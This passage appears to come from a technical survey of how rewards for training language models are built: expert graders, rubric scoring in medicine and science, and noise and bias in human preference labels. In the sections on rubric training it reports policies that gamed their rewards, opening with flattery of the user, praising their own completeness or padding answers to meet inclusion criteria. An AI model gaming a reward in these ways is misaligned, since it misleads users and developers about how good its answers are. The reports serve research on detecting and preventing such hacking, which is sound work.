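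Some fixed graders have been more reliable. In *QED* (2026), a GPT-5.5 grader accepted 17 of 214 attempted proofs in 18 research projects, and experts accepted all 17. With such a small sample, the true rate of false acceptance could still be as high as 16%. Qu and colleagues trained a policy against a small fixed grader with no KL penalty, and the policy's scores also rose under a different judge, Gemini 3 Pro. An experienced evaluator on the team mostly agreed with Gemini's marks and found one serious discrepancy, a geometry proof with an algebraic error and too many gaps. The evaluator was looking for proofs that fooled Gemini, so they could have missed weaknesses specific to the small grader.

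## Scoring criteria written by specialists: rubrics in medicine and science

DeepSeek's experts scored whole proofs, and a grader model learned their standard from the scores. Experts can also write their standard down as a *rubric*, a list of criteria for judging an answer, usually with a weight for each. A language model then checks each answer against the list. Rubrics suit medicine and much of science, where a good answer has to do several things at once and no program can check them. In the main training experiments, however, language models wrote most of the criteria, and experts often contributed a reference answer instead.

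### From a list of criteria to a reward

Let $w_j$ be the weight of criterion $j$, and let $c_j$ be 1 if the judge finds that the completion meets it and 0 otherwise. The reward is the points earned divided by the positive points available:

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j > 0} w_j}$$

HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, uses this rule. The documentation of a public reimplementation, Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, illustrates it with a woman with type 2 diabetes who is afraid of needles and asks what she should know before starting insulin. The criteria and points below come from that illustration, and the four completions are hypothetical:

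| Criterion | Points | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why doctors prescribe insulin | 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Gives instructions for safety monitoring | 7 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Recommends asking a professional about doses | 4 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Invents clinical information | −8 | no | no | yes | yes |
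| Explains too technically | −2 | no | yes | no | no |
| **Total** | | 22 | 14 | 14 | −3 |
| **Reward** | | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.64 | −0.14 |
| **Advantage in GRPO** | | 1.12 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.62 |

B, a dry answer that ignores the patient's fear, earns the same reward as C, a complete answer with an invented medical fact. Despite the 8-point penalty, C has a positive advantage, so the policy becomes slightly more likely to write answers like it.

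In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) object to summing points, partly because different patterns of verdicts can earn the same reward. They add that a criterion's weight expresses how much it should count, not how well it separates the completions being compared. In the table, all four completions explain why doctors prescribe insulin, so those 5 points have no effect on the advantages. Their alternative uses each criterion's text to estimate how hard the criterion is to meet and how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. It then estimates an answer's quality from the whole pattern of verdicts.

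Dividing by 22 has no effect on the advantages either, because GRPO's own division cancels it.

### How HealthBench's physicians wrote and applied the criteria

OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries and, according to the National Law Review, covered 26 specialties. The physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations about health. About 39% of the criteria concern completeness and 33% accuracy, and the rest cover awareness of context, communication and following instructions. Another 34 *consensus criteria*, which several physicians validated, apply to many conversations. They include whether an answer tells a patient with an emergency to get care.

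OpenAI also published 60,896 judgements by physicians on whether a completion met one of the consensus criteria. Two physicians judged most cases. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Of all the verdicts, 77% were "met", and two physicians who each said "met" at random at that rate would disagree in just 35% of cases. Agreement between the physicians was therefore only about 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures cover only the 34 consensus criteria. The criteria written for a single conversation may be easier to apply, since many of them require one particular fact.

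Choosing different physicians would hardly reduce disagreement. Differences in leniency between physicians explain 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, and discarding the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Differences between criteria explain another 15.8% of the variance, and the remaining 81.8% depends on the particular case. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. But missing context explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

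Physicians agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers but disagreed about borderline ones. This pattern is partly circular, because Borgohain and Mariathas used the same votes to measure an answer's quality, but some of it remained when they left out the case in question. The disagreement matters for GRPO because a policy's completions for the same prompt are often similar in quality, so the rubric has to distinguish between answers that physicians themselves might disagree about.

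Agreement can be lower still on a graded scale. On ER-Reason, a benchmark based on emergency-department records, physicians gave the same score for the final diagnosis 52.6% of the time, according to *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026).

The model judge, GPT-4.1, agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. OpenAI measured this agreement by macro F1, which averages performance on "met" and "not met" cases so that the rarer verdict counts equally. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, while a judge that always answered "met" would score about 0.44. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written medical summaries, repeated the test on 3,000 cases and got 0.707. *Health-SCORE* (2026) cites OpenAI figures showing that GPT-4.1 matched or exceeded the average physician's agreement with colleagues in five of seven themes and never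 fell in the bottom third. But the physicians often disagree, so matching them is a modest standard for a reward.

Switching judges changes the scores more than the rankings. *MedPsy* (2026), a report on small medical models, used three judges. One gave consistently high scores and another consistently low ones, but all three ranked the released models in the same order. In GRPO, a judge's strictness does no harm if it applies equally to every completion, but it changes what the policy learns if it applies only to certain criteria.

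### Rubrics as the training reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, about 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each medical prompt from a reference answer, and o3-mini did the same for each science prompt. The rubrics had seven or eight criteria on average. GPT-4o-mini judged 16 completions per prompt.

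The team tried two ways of turning the rubric into a reward. The first was a weighted sum, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In the second, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the completion a single score from 1 to 10. The single score worked better overall, and the team calls fixed weights potentially brittle.

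The pitfall criteria may have been part of the problem. A positive weight makes sense only if the criterion describes avoiding a mistake. But the instructions for writing rubrics called for pitfalls beginning "Does not mention", and in one of the paper's examples, about treating severe acidosis with bicarbonate, the pitfall is failing to mention the danger of overcorrection. If the software applied the positive weight to that wording, a completion earned points for omitting the warning.

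The main baseline was the same judge giving a score from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric method achieved relative gains over this baseline of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Rubrics had a small advantage when the judge without a rubric could compare the completion with a reference answer.

GPT-4o-mini was the judge both in training and on HealthBench, so some of the gain there could come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The GPQA result doesn't have this weakness, because a multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong. It suggests that training on rubrics made the policy better at science, not just at presentation.

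Later work tries to use the rubric's structure during training. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) groups the criteria by the ability they test and gives extra attention to weak abilities. It reports gains over the starting policy of up to 7.43 on scientific questions. Training can also combine rubrics with an answer checker. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes two such studies. In one, using checked rewards for problems with fixed answers and rubrics for open questions did better than using either alone. The other used rubrics to penalise spurious steps in mathematics that a checker would miss.

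### Criteria from physicians and from models

HealthBench let Gunjal and colleagues compare physicians' criteria with a model's. They trained on about 3,500 of its conversations and tested on another 1,000, always scoring the test with the physicians' criteria:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating the expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score, no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
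| Judge's score, with reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on reference answer | 35.9% |

Physicians' criteria did no better than a model's, even though physicians had also written the test's criteria. The model's criteria scored 1.1 points higher, which is too small a difference to treat as real. Inspect Evals reports standard errors of about 1.9 points on 250 conversations, which implies about 1 point on 1,000 conversations and 1.4 points for the difference between two independent results. Results also vary between training runs. Another of the paper's tables lists 37.2% for what appears to be the same method that scored 35.9%.

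The expert's knowledge mattered. Rubrics the model wrote without the reference answer led to a score 3.9 points lower. The team claims that even this version significantly beat the judge with a reference answer, but the difference was 0.3 points. Rubrics from a stronger writer, GPT-4o, recovered some of the loss, leading to 34.2% without reference answers. The reference answers were also much more useful as a source of criteria than as text to imitate. Experts may therefore contribute just as much by writing a good answer and letting a model extract the criteria as by writing the criteria themselves, at least for a policy of this size, which still fails most of the criteria.

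Models do less well when the rubrics themselves are compared. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models given no examples captured some of the general intent of HealthBench's criteria but missed the fine-grained clinical ones. In *AdaRubric* (2026), five experts rated rubrics for 60 agent tasks, such as using websites, from 1 to 5. Expert-designed rubrics scored 4.5 for completeness, generated ones 4.1 and generic ones 1.6. Most of the generated rubrics' omissions were unusual cases. *RUBAS* (2026), on the safety of agents, found that a rubric revised by people was generally stricter than those written by three models.

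Developers are now trying to close this gap without more expert work. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, have a model draft several rubrics, keep the one that best separates example responses, add missing criteria and remove shallow ones. On five benchmarks, the resulting scores agreed with those from expert-written rubrics 9% better than the best rival method's did. A nine-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on these rubrics scored 4.5% better on HealthBench than one trained on the strongest rival's. Both figures are comparisons between rubric generators, and neither shows how well the model would have done if trained on expert-written rubrics. Ranasinghe, Pakin and O'Malley, in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, instead derived rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. During training, the judge can consult material that the policy never sees.

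### Rubrics for writing and empathy

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, used more than 10,000 rubrics written by people, models or both together. Their tasks were mainly creative writing, emotional support and following instructions. After training on just over 5,000 examples, Qwen3-30B-A3B's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 65.3 to 70.5. Much of that gain came from a 13-point rise on Judgemark, without which the average gain is 3.9 points. The team compared the trained model with the original model and the much larger DeepSeek-V3, but didn't train a version on a different reward, so the result can't show that rubrics work better than a preference model.

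Huang and colleagues conclude that the training preserved general and reasoning ability. The average on five reasoning tests fell by only 0.4 points, but this combines gains in competition mathematics with losses of 2.7 points on GPQA-Diamond and 4.3 on LiveCodeBench. A version trained only on creativity and empathy rubrics also lost about 6 points on each of two instruction-following tests, so the team trained in stages, starting with instruction following.

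Early in training, the policy learned to exploit particular criteria by opening with praise for the user's question or remarking on how complete its own answer was. (Bhaskar and colleagues saw similar self-praise when they trained on a preference model.) Huang and colleagues went through the completions with suspiciously high rewards, listed the tricks and wrote a new rubric to detect them. Any completion this rubric caught got a total reward of zero. They report that this prevented collapses and allowed longer training. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a retest of their released model. It describes rubrics as promising but finds that reliable gains depend on how developers construct them and what other rewards they combine them with.

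### Rubrics and preference models

Gunjal and colleagues argue that preference models overfit to superficial features such as length and need many comparisons, but they did not train one and used a judge's direct scores as baselines. Viswanathan and colleagues make a stronger claim in the title of their 2025 paper, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*. Gunjal and colleagues group that paper with work mostly outside reasoning.

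*AdaRubric* compares rubrics with a learned evaluator, again on web tasks. After 3,000 training steps, a policy rewarded by its best rubric method completed 27.4% of the tasks, compared with 21.2% for one rewarded by Prometheus, a model specialised in evaluating other models' outputs, and 18.7% for one rewarded by a single score from GPT-4. A model wrote the rubrics here too. None of these studies ran a fair test for medicine and science, which would have the same specialists write criteria and compare pairs of answers, then train one policy on the criteria and another on the comparisons.

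The two kinds of reward can also be combined. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, used criteria to decide which of two answers is better and trained reward models on the resulting pairs. They started from 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Four language models answered each question using retrieved passages, which contained the necessary evidence in half the cases. When the evidence was there, the team compared answers on four criteria in a fixed order:

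1. whether the model attempted an answer;
2. whether the passages support it;
3. whether it is correct;
4. whether it is complete.

The first criterion on which two answers differ settles the preference. When the evidence was missing, declining to answer was better than trying.

Applying the criteria in order of priority avoids the tie in the insulin example. If the criterion against inventing clinical information came first, B would beat C no matter how many other criteria C met. But this method doesn't measure how much better one answer is than another, and a tiny difference on an early criterion outweighs a large difference on a later one.

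The procedure produced 1,220 pairs. Training reward models on these and general pairs, with answer lengths balanced, raised their accuracy at picking the better answer by up to 25.6 percentage points. Experts wrote the questions, but a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, supplied the labels on all four criteria. Labels from other model judges preserved 91.7% of the preferences and reversed 1.2%. These figures measure agreement between models, and lawyers might disagree with all of them. The team did not use the reward models to train a policy.

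### Choosing a judge by its agreement with experts

Specialists can also help choose the judge. In *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards*, Gan, Mooney and colleagues (2025) wanted a judge for automatically written data-analysis reports, each consisting of a chart and an interpretation. They wrote three sets of judging instructions, from easy to harsh, and had four people with extensive data science experience compare reports in pairs. They kept the judge whose ranking best matched the human ranking.

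The harsh judge agreed most closely with the expert annotators, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.55 on one dataset and 0.65 on another. A τ of 0.55 means that the judge and an annotator put about 78% of pairs in the same order. But each judge ranked only five reports per dataset, which gives ten pairs, or 40 comparisons across the four annotators. On each dataset, the harsh judge's lead over the runner-up was about two of those 40 comparisons. This is enough data to rule out a judge that ranked reports almost at random, but hardly enough to distinguish between the three plausible ones.

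Gan and colleagues used the judge to select reports, not to train a model. Selection raised the average score from 61.6 to 65.9 out of 100, but the same judge gave those scores. They had checked the judge's instructions against human judgments using GPT-4o, but ran the main experiment with the smaller GPT-4.1-nano.

### Whether a rubric is another hand-built proxy

A sceptic can object that somebody still has to choose the criteria and weights, and that a policy can learn to satisfy them without giving better answers. Rubrics would then replace one crude formula with thousands of small ones. Defenders reply that the criteria are specific to each question and that anyone can read them. *CDRRM* (2026), for instance, contrasts transparent rubrics with preference models, whose opaque scores it considers inherently prone to reward hacking.

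The evidence partly supports the point about specificity. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, a fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each question. A policy trained on Sahoo's formula could earn points on every problem by adding "first" and "second", while a criterion that requires a fact about blood volume in pregnancy gives points on only one question.

But criteria written separately can share a weakness. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues studied this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which shares three authors with *Rubrics as Rewards*. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), 90.2% of the weight in the study's rubrics was on criteria for what an answer should include. A policy can meet more of these by writing more. During training, the share of them that the policy met rose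 from 27.6% to 42.5%, while it did worse on criteria for what to leave out. Judges' ratings for completeness rose, but those for conciseness, factual correctness and overall quality fell. The judge with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The survey attributes the problem to the rubrics because it occurred even with a strong judge. The judges without a rubric were also language models, so people might not prefer the original model as often.

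On HealthBench, physicians who answered without AI scored 0.13, below the 0.16 of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from early 2023. The physicians probably scored lower because they wrote short answers, not because their medical judgment was worse. The criteria mostly measure completeness and accuracy, so short answers would lose credit for what they left out.

But rubrics don't always make answers longer. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run on expert-curated criteria for following complex instructions. The average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the answers became 33% shorter. The gain in score is somewhat uncertain because the same 81 prompts were used both to choose the best checkpoint and to measure it.

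Readable criteria mainly make repairs easier. Adding up the weights in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics before training would have shown that nearly all of them rewarded inclusion. Huang and colleagues read their policy's completions, found ways it was exploiting the reward, and wrote a rule against them. This is harder to do with a preference model because its standard is spread over millions of parameters. *RubricArmor* (2026) simulates how a policy might exploit a rubric and repairs the faults it finds before training. Readable criteria are less informative in Gunjal and colleagues' best-performing method, where the judge reads them and returns a single number that doesn't show how it weighed them.

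Examples of expert work can help repair flawed rubrics. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a model's scientific writing scored 4.2 points higher than that of human experts under the first rubrics. Such rubrics can reward sections that fluently restate material from the whole paper, and penalise experts for details they deliberately left out. A language model revised the criteria over several rounds, using cases in which they had failed to favour the experts. The experts then led by 2.8 points on papers not used for the revisions.

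## How noisy human preference labels are, and what can be done about it

A preference label records which of two completions someone chose, but not the standard they used, which a rubric would put in writing. Another person, or the same person on another day, may choose differently. A preference model trained on thousands of these choices also learns from the mistakes in them.

In the first large RLHF projects, people often disagreed about which of two responses was better. Choosing at random would produce 50% agreement. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports that the people who labelled its training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports only about 63% agreement between researchers and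 crowdworkers.

Agreement of 73% corresponds to an error rate of about 16%, and agreement of 63% to about 25%, under the formula that gave about 5% for the experts who judged Dekoninck and colleagues' proofs. The formula assumes that both raters are looking for the same better completion and err independently.

People can disagree without anyone making a mistake. If 70% of people prefer the first completion, two people picked at random agree only 58% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model fits that 70/30 split by giving the two completions similar scores. A developer can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether the raters were careless or the completions were equally good.

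### Specialists working without models: HelpSteer3-Preference

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public Nvidia dataset of 40,476 response pairs. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions labelled the pairs. They needed a relevant degree to judge science and mathematics, and work experience in software engineering to judge code. They could search the web but not use language models.

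Between three and five people judged each pair. They chose one of six verdicts, from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. The team then cleaned the data:

1. It removed every pair for which any rater had marked both responses as invalid.
2. For each remaining pair, it kept the three verdicts closest to each other.
3. It discarded the pair if those three still differed by more than 2.
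4. It averaged the three verdicts and rounded the result. Pairs that came out at 0 stayed in the dataset but not in the training of reward models.

Under these rules, the three remaining raters favoured the same response in every pair used for training. Three verdicts within 2 points of each other can favour different responses only if they mix −1 and 1, and the average of such a mix always rounds to 0, which excludes the pair. But this unanimity can result from discarding the verdicts that disagreed. If five people answer 3, 3, 2, −2 and −3, the team keeps the first three verdicts, and a 3–2 split becomes a strong unanimous preference.

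The reported agreement is 0.89 on a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large differences more heavily than small ones, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues measured it after the cleaning, which they name as one reason it is so high. If three raters chose among the six verdicts at random, the 2-point limit on disagreement would remove 72% of the pairs, and kappa on the rest would be about 0.83. A reader therefore can't conclude much from 0.89 without knowing how many pairs the team discarded.

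Better evidence that the labels contain real information comes from the reward models trained on them. All the models below started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can spot small errors when the style of the responses varies, and JudgeBench tests whether it can tell correct answers from incorrect ones on difficult questions. The figures are accuracies in percent:

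| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, English (general, science and code) | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| HelpSteer3, other languages | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| HelpSteer3, everything | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| HelpSteer3, science only | 78.4 | 68.9 |
| HelpSteer3, code only | 73.5 | 72.0 |
| HelpSteer2, Nvidia's earlier dataset | 77.3 | 68.6 |
| Skywork's first preference dataset | 73.6 | 64.9 |

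Wang and colleagues report an improvement of about 10 points over earlier reward models. This figure uses their best result on each test, which came from two different reward models, and the earlier models were built on different starting models. When the starting model is the same, the gain over HelpSteer2 is about 5 points on each test, and a single model trained on all the new data gains at most about 1 point.

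The result for code is the most instructive for reasoning. A reward model trained only on labels from experienced programmers scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions, barely above chance. (Judging by the percentages, there are only 42 of these questions, so the margin of error is about 15 points.) JudgeBench counts only correctness, but Wang and colleagues had asked the programmers to consider comments and coding style too, so the labels may accurately reflect what the programmers were asked to judge. When a checker has already tested the code, a readability score might be what the developer needs from the continuous reward channel.

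### A few people guiding many models: Skywork-Reward-V2

The company Skywork AI took nearly the opposite approach. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started with 40 million pairs that others had already published, most of them labeled by language models. Fewer than 20 people, including some of the authors, checked a small part of this collection. They produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total.

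These people could use search engines and language models but had to make the final decision themselves. For each pair, they received a model-written description of the task, the qualities a good answer should have and instructions for judging it. The team called the human labels "gold". Language models then labelled many more pairs, with up to eight similar gold-labelled pairs as examples each time. The team trained a reward model on the models' labels, tested it on the gold ones, looked for new pairs like those it got wrong, and repeated the process eight times.

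The second stage used no human labelling. The team trained a separate reward model on the gold labels and used it to filter the rest of the collection. Some pairs passed because their original label agreed with this model and with either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage. In total, 26 million pairs passed and 14 million failed.

The team later had people check random samples of the filtered pairs. The checkers agreed with the original label on 86% of the pairs the filter had kept, and preferred the other response on 92% of the pairs it had flagged as wrongly labelled. If these rates held for all 26 million kept and 14 million discarded pairs, about 41% of the original labels would have been wrong, not far from the 50% expected of random labels. This estimate is rough because the samples may not represent the whole collection, but it would explain why adding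 12 million uncurated pairs in an earlier experiment had almost no effect.

The table shows the average benchmark score of a reward model after the eight rounds of the first stage, in an earlier version of the project:

| Training labels | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models alone | 74.2 |
| Filtered with people's guidance | 79.0 |
| Filtered with people's guidance, rejected labels reversed | 83.0 |

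Reversing the rejected labels helped, which could not have happened if most of them had been correct. It brought almost no benefit when models alone did the filtering (74.5), presumably because many of the labels they rejected were correct.

The information and tools that labelers had also affected the results. In an experiment on one round, the reward model scored 71.0 before any new labels. It scored 71.4 with labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses, 72.1 when labelers also had the descriptions and instructions, and 74.2 when they could also use search engines and language models. The three sets of pairs already differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the first gain may be due to chance, but the last is too large to be.

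The reward models have at most eight billion parameters. The best of those trained on the 26 million pairs averages 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters. Training with the smaller model improved Bhaskar and colleagues' chat results, but their policy lost general knowledge. A small amount of careful human work evidently improved the labels a great deal, though most of the final labels came from models.

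### Whether models label mathematics and code better than people

In a list of lessons learned, Liu and colleagues write that language models are more efficient and reliable than human annotators on mathematics and coding questions. The paper gives no figures for the two subjects separately. If the claim is correct, there would be little reason to collect human preferences for reasoning.

The closest measurement is a relabelling of the gold pairs. The team split them into objective pairs, which include mathematics, code and factual questions, and subjective ones, and then compared new labels with the gold ones:

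| Who labelled | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Models and people together | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

On objective pairs, people working without models agreed with the gold labels more often than models did. This points against the claim but doesn't refute it. The results on factual questions may hide an advantage for models in mathematics. People had also made the gold labels with help from models, so neither group's score is independent of those labels. The last row is especially hard to interpret because its examples came from the same gold collection.

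The choice of model makes a large difference on JudgeBench, where the correct answers don't depend on human labels. GPT-4o scored 75.0% on mathematics and 59.5% on coding, while the reasoning model o3-mini, at its highest effort, scored 87.5% and 100%. These scores support Liu and colleagues' recommendation to use models with advanced reasoning for this work, but the paper reports no human scores on the same questions.

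The comparison also depends on the annotators' expertise. Liu and colleagues note that their annotators may not be experts in every kind of mathematics or code, and that tools are the only practical solution unless a developer pays for experts. Their claim therefore compares a general annotator with a strong model, and it is plausible for problems with a short final answer, particularly since models have improved since 2025. We can infer little from it about a mathematician judging a proof. Kong and colleagues had experts annotate university-level proofs, and GPT-5.5 still accepted more than a quarter of the invalid ones.

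### Slips, tastes, missing knowledge and shared biases

The remedy for a bad label depends on why it is bad. The label may be a *slip*, a choice the same rater would not repeat. Raters may also choose consistently but want different things, or not know enough to tell which answer is right. Or most raters may be drawn to the same irrelevant feature, and so agree on the wrong answer.

The most direct way to measure slips is to ask the same person twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, where one answer in each pair used personal information about them. Ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Under the earlier formula, this corresponds to a slip in one judgement out of five, although some of the changes may have been from a preference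 to a tie.

People repeated their original choice 73.9% of the time when their preference was strong (46 pairs) and 58.6% of the time when it was slight (29 pairs). With so few pairs, this difference could be chance, and the overall result has a margin of error of at least 11 points. The questions were about personalised chat, where two answers may be equally useful, so a mathematician rereading a flawed proof would probably be more consistent.

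The same study indicates roughly how much tastes vary. Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which do well on benchmarks, and other automatic judges predicted participants' clear preferences only about 59% of the time. A model fitted to the participants' own judgements, with features for how an answer used personal information, reached 72.8%. Part of the general models' error therefore came from missing learnable preferences about what these people wanted from an assistant.

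Agreeing on a standard in advance removes some differences of taste. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark covering text, images, audio and video, and had three doctoral students in computer science judge each pair of responses by a written criterion. The team discarded 23% of the original items because the criterion was invalid, then still discarded 15% of the pairs because the students' preferences conflicted.

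Besides adding noise, mixing incompatible tastes may lead a reward model to rely on irrelevant features such as text format. Liu and colleagues observed this tendency in early experiments that trained reward models on pairs with opposite preferences, and they say it needs more study. It is plausible because when the content no longer predicts the labels, a model can still fit some of them using a feature that predicts only a few.

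Some of the noise in human labels seems to come from missing knowledge. In Skywork's relabelling test, adding language models to human judgement raised agreement with the gold labels from 81% to 87% on objective pairs but only from 76% to 77% on subjective ones. We would expect this if people lacked facts when judging the objective pairs and disagreed about what they liked when judging the subjective ones. However, language models also helped produce the gold labels, which may account for some of the gain.

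Biases that raters share are harder to detect because they raise agreement. One test is to make the wrong answer longer and see whether the reward model changes its mind. Wang and colleagues did this with RM-Bench's responses, always using a short correct answer:

| Wrong answer | English reward model | Multilingual reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Long | 59.8% | 78.3% |
| Long, with headings, lists and bold text | 54.9% | 76.7% |

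The figures are the share of comparisons in which the reward model preferred the correct answer. Length alone lowered the English model's score by 25 points, even though its data had the highest agreement scores. The raters may not be to blame, because careful labels would also have taught the model to favour length if longer answers really were better in most of the training pairs.

Liu and colleagues trained the same reward model on each of about 40 public datasets. The one trained on about 100,000 public votes from Chatbot Arena was the best at predicting other votes from that site (69.4%), but it scored only 58.4% on RM-Bench, where a model can't rely on style. Training on HelpSteer3 gave 65.5% on the Chatbot Arena votes and 70.4% on RM-Bench. Purely random votes would not have helped the model predict new ones, so the voters must have shared some preferences, many of them apparently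 unrelated to correctness.

How confident an answer sounds also affects how people judge it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had models write answers in more and less assertive tones and found that the tone changed how many factual errors people noticed. This is a serious problem for reasoning, because judges need to catch wrong results even when the derivation sounds confident.

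### What random flips do to the scores

Suppose that a share $p$ of careful judges would prefer completion A to completion B, and that each label then flips with probability $e$ for reasons unrelated to the pair. A label favours A if a judge preferred A and the label did not flip, or if a judge preferred B and it did:

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $e = 0.25$, the observed share is 0.7. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between the two scores is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so it shrinks from 2.20 to 0.85. Other preferences shrink by different amounts:

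| True share preferring A | Observed share | True score gap | Learned score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.525 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 2.20 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 0.745 | 4.60 | 1.07 |

Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula gives $p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)(p - \tfrac12)$, so A remains the more frequent choice whenever $e$ is below one half. With enough labels, a preference model trained on noisy choices between A and B still gives A the higher score.

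Flipped labels distort the gaps between scores more than their order. At a flip rate of 25%, no gap can exceed $\log 3$, or 1.10, however clear the true preference is, so an obvious blunder and a moderate weakness end up with similar scores. The flips also break the Bradley-Terry model's assumption that gaps add up. If A beats B and B beats C by 2.20 each, A should beat C by 4.39, but the observed gaps are 0.85, 0.85 and 1.07, which no set of three scores can fit.

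GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel a uniform shrinkage, but it can't undo the uneven compression or restore information that the labels lack. To estimate a nearly even preference as precisely as with clean labels, a developer needs $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels, or four times as many at $e = 0.25$. For a true share of 0.9, the developer needs about nine times as many at the same error rate. With too few labels, the learned order can easily be wrong, even though it would be right with enough of them.

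Flipped labels also make reward models look less accurate than they are. A model that picks the truly better completion 85% of the time agrees with labels that have a 20% flip rate only $0.85 \times 0.8 + 0.15 \times 0.2 = 71\%$ of the time. The 60–70% accuracies that worried Sahoo may therefore partly reflect errors in the test labels.

### Why a shared bias does not wash out

Now suppose that the raters make no slips but all give extra credit for length. If the true scores are $r_A$ and $r_B$ and the lengths are $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$, they prefer A with probability

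$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + b\,(\ell_A - \ell_B)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $b$ is the strength of the bias. These choices fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, with scores of $r + b\ell$ instead of $r$. More labels only make the estimate of the wrong scores more precise.

Suppose solution A is short and correct, with a true quality lead of 1 over solution B, but judges' shared bias toward length adds 1.5 to B's score. Without the bias, 73% of judges would choose A. With the bias, A trails by 0.5 and 62% choose B. Random label flips at a rate below one half would not reverse the majority preference, but a shared bias does so whenever an irrelevant feature adds more to the worse answer's score than the better answer's lead in quality. The correct answer therefore loses most often in close comparisons, such as those between completions from the same policy.

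### Repeated labels and unanimous votes

Asking several people to judge the same pair helps with slips. The next table compares ways of using three labels for each pair. The flips are random with a rate of 25%, for pairs in which one completion is clearly better, and the biased raters are those from the example above:

| Rule | Wrong labels, random flips | Wrong labels, shared bias |
|---|---|---|
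| Use one label | 25% | 62% |
| Take the majority of three | 16% | 68% |
| Keep only unanimous pairs | 4% | 82% |

Keeping only the pairs on which all raters agree removes nearly all random errors but discards 56% of the pairs. When raters are biased, the same rule discards 70% of the pairs and leaves a less accurate set of labels, because it keeps the pairs where bias influenced the raters most. HelpSteer3's filter resembles this rule, so the excellent agreement among its raters is consistent with the English reward model's sensitivity to length.

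Even when errors are random, labeling the same pair repeatedly uses up labels that could go to new pairs. If new pairs are cheap, labeling three pairs once each usually teaches a preference model more than taking a majority vote of three labels on one pair. The strongest reason to collect overlapping labels is to measure disagreement and find unreliable raters. Wang and colleagues and Jin and colleagues publish only the filtered results and don't train a reward model on the unfiltered labels for comparison, so neither project measures its filter's effect.

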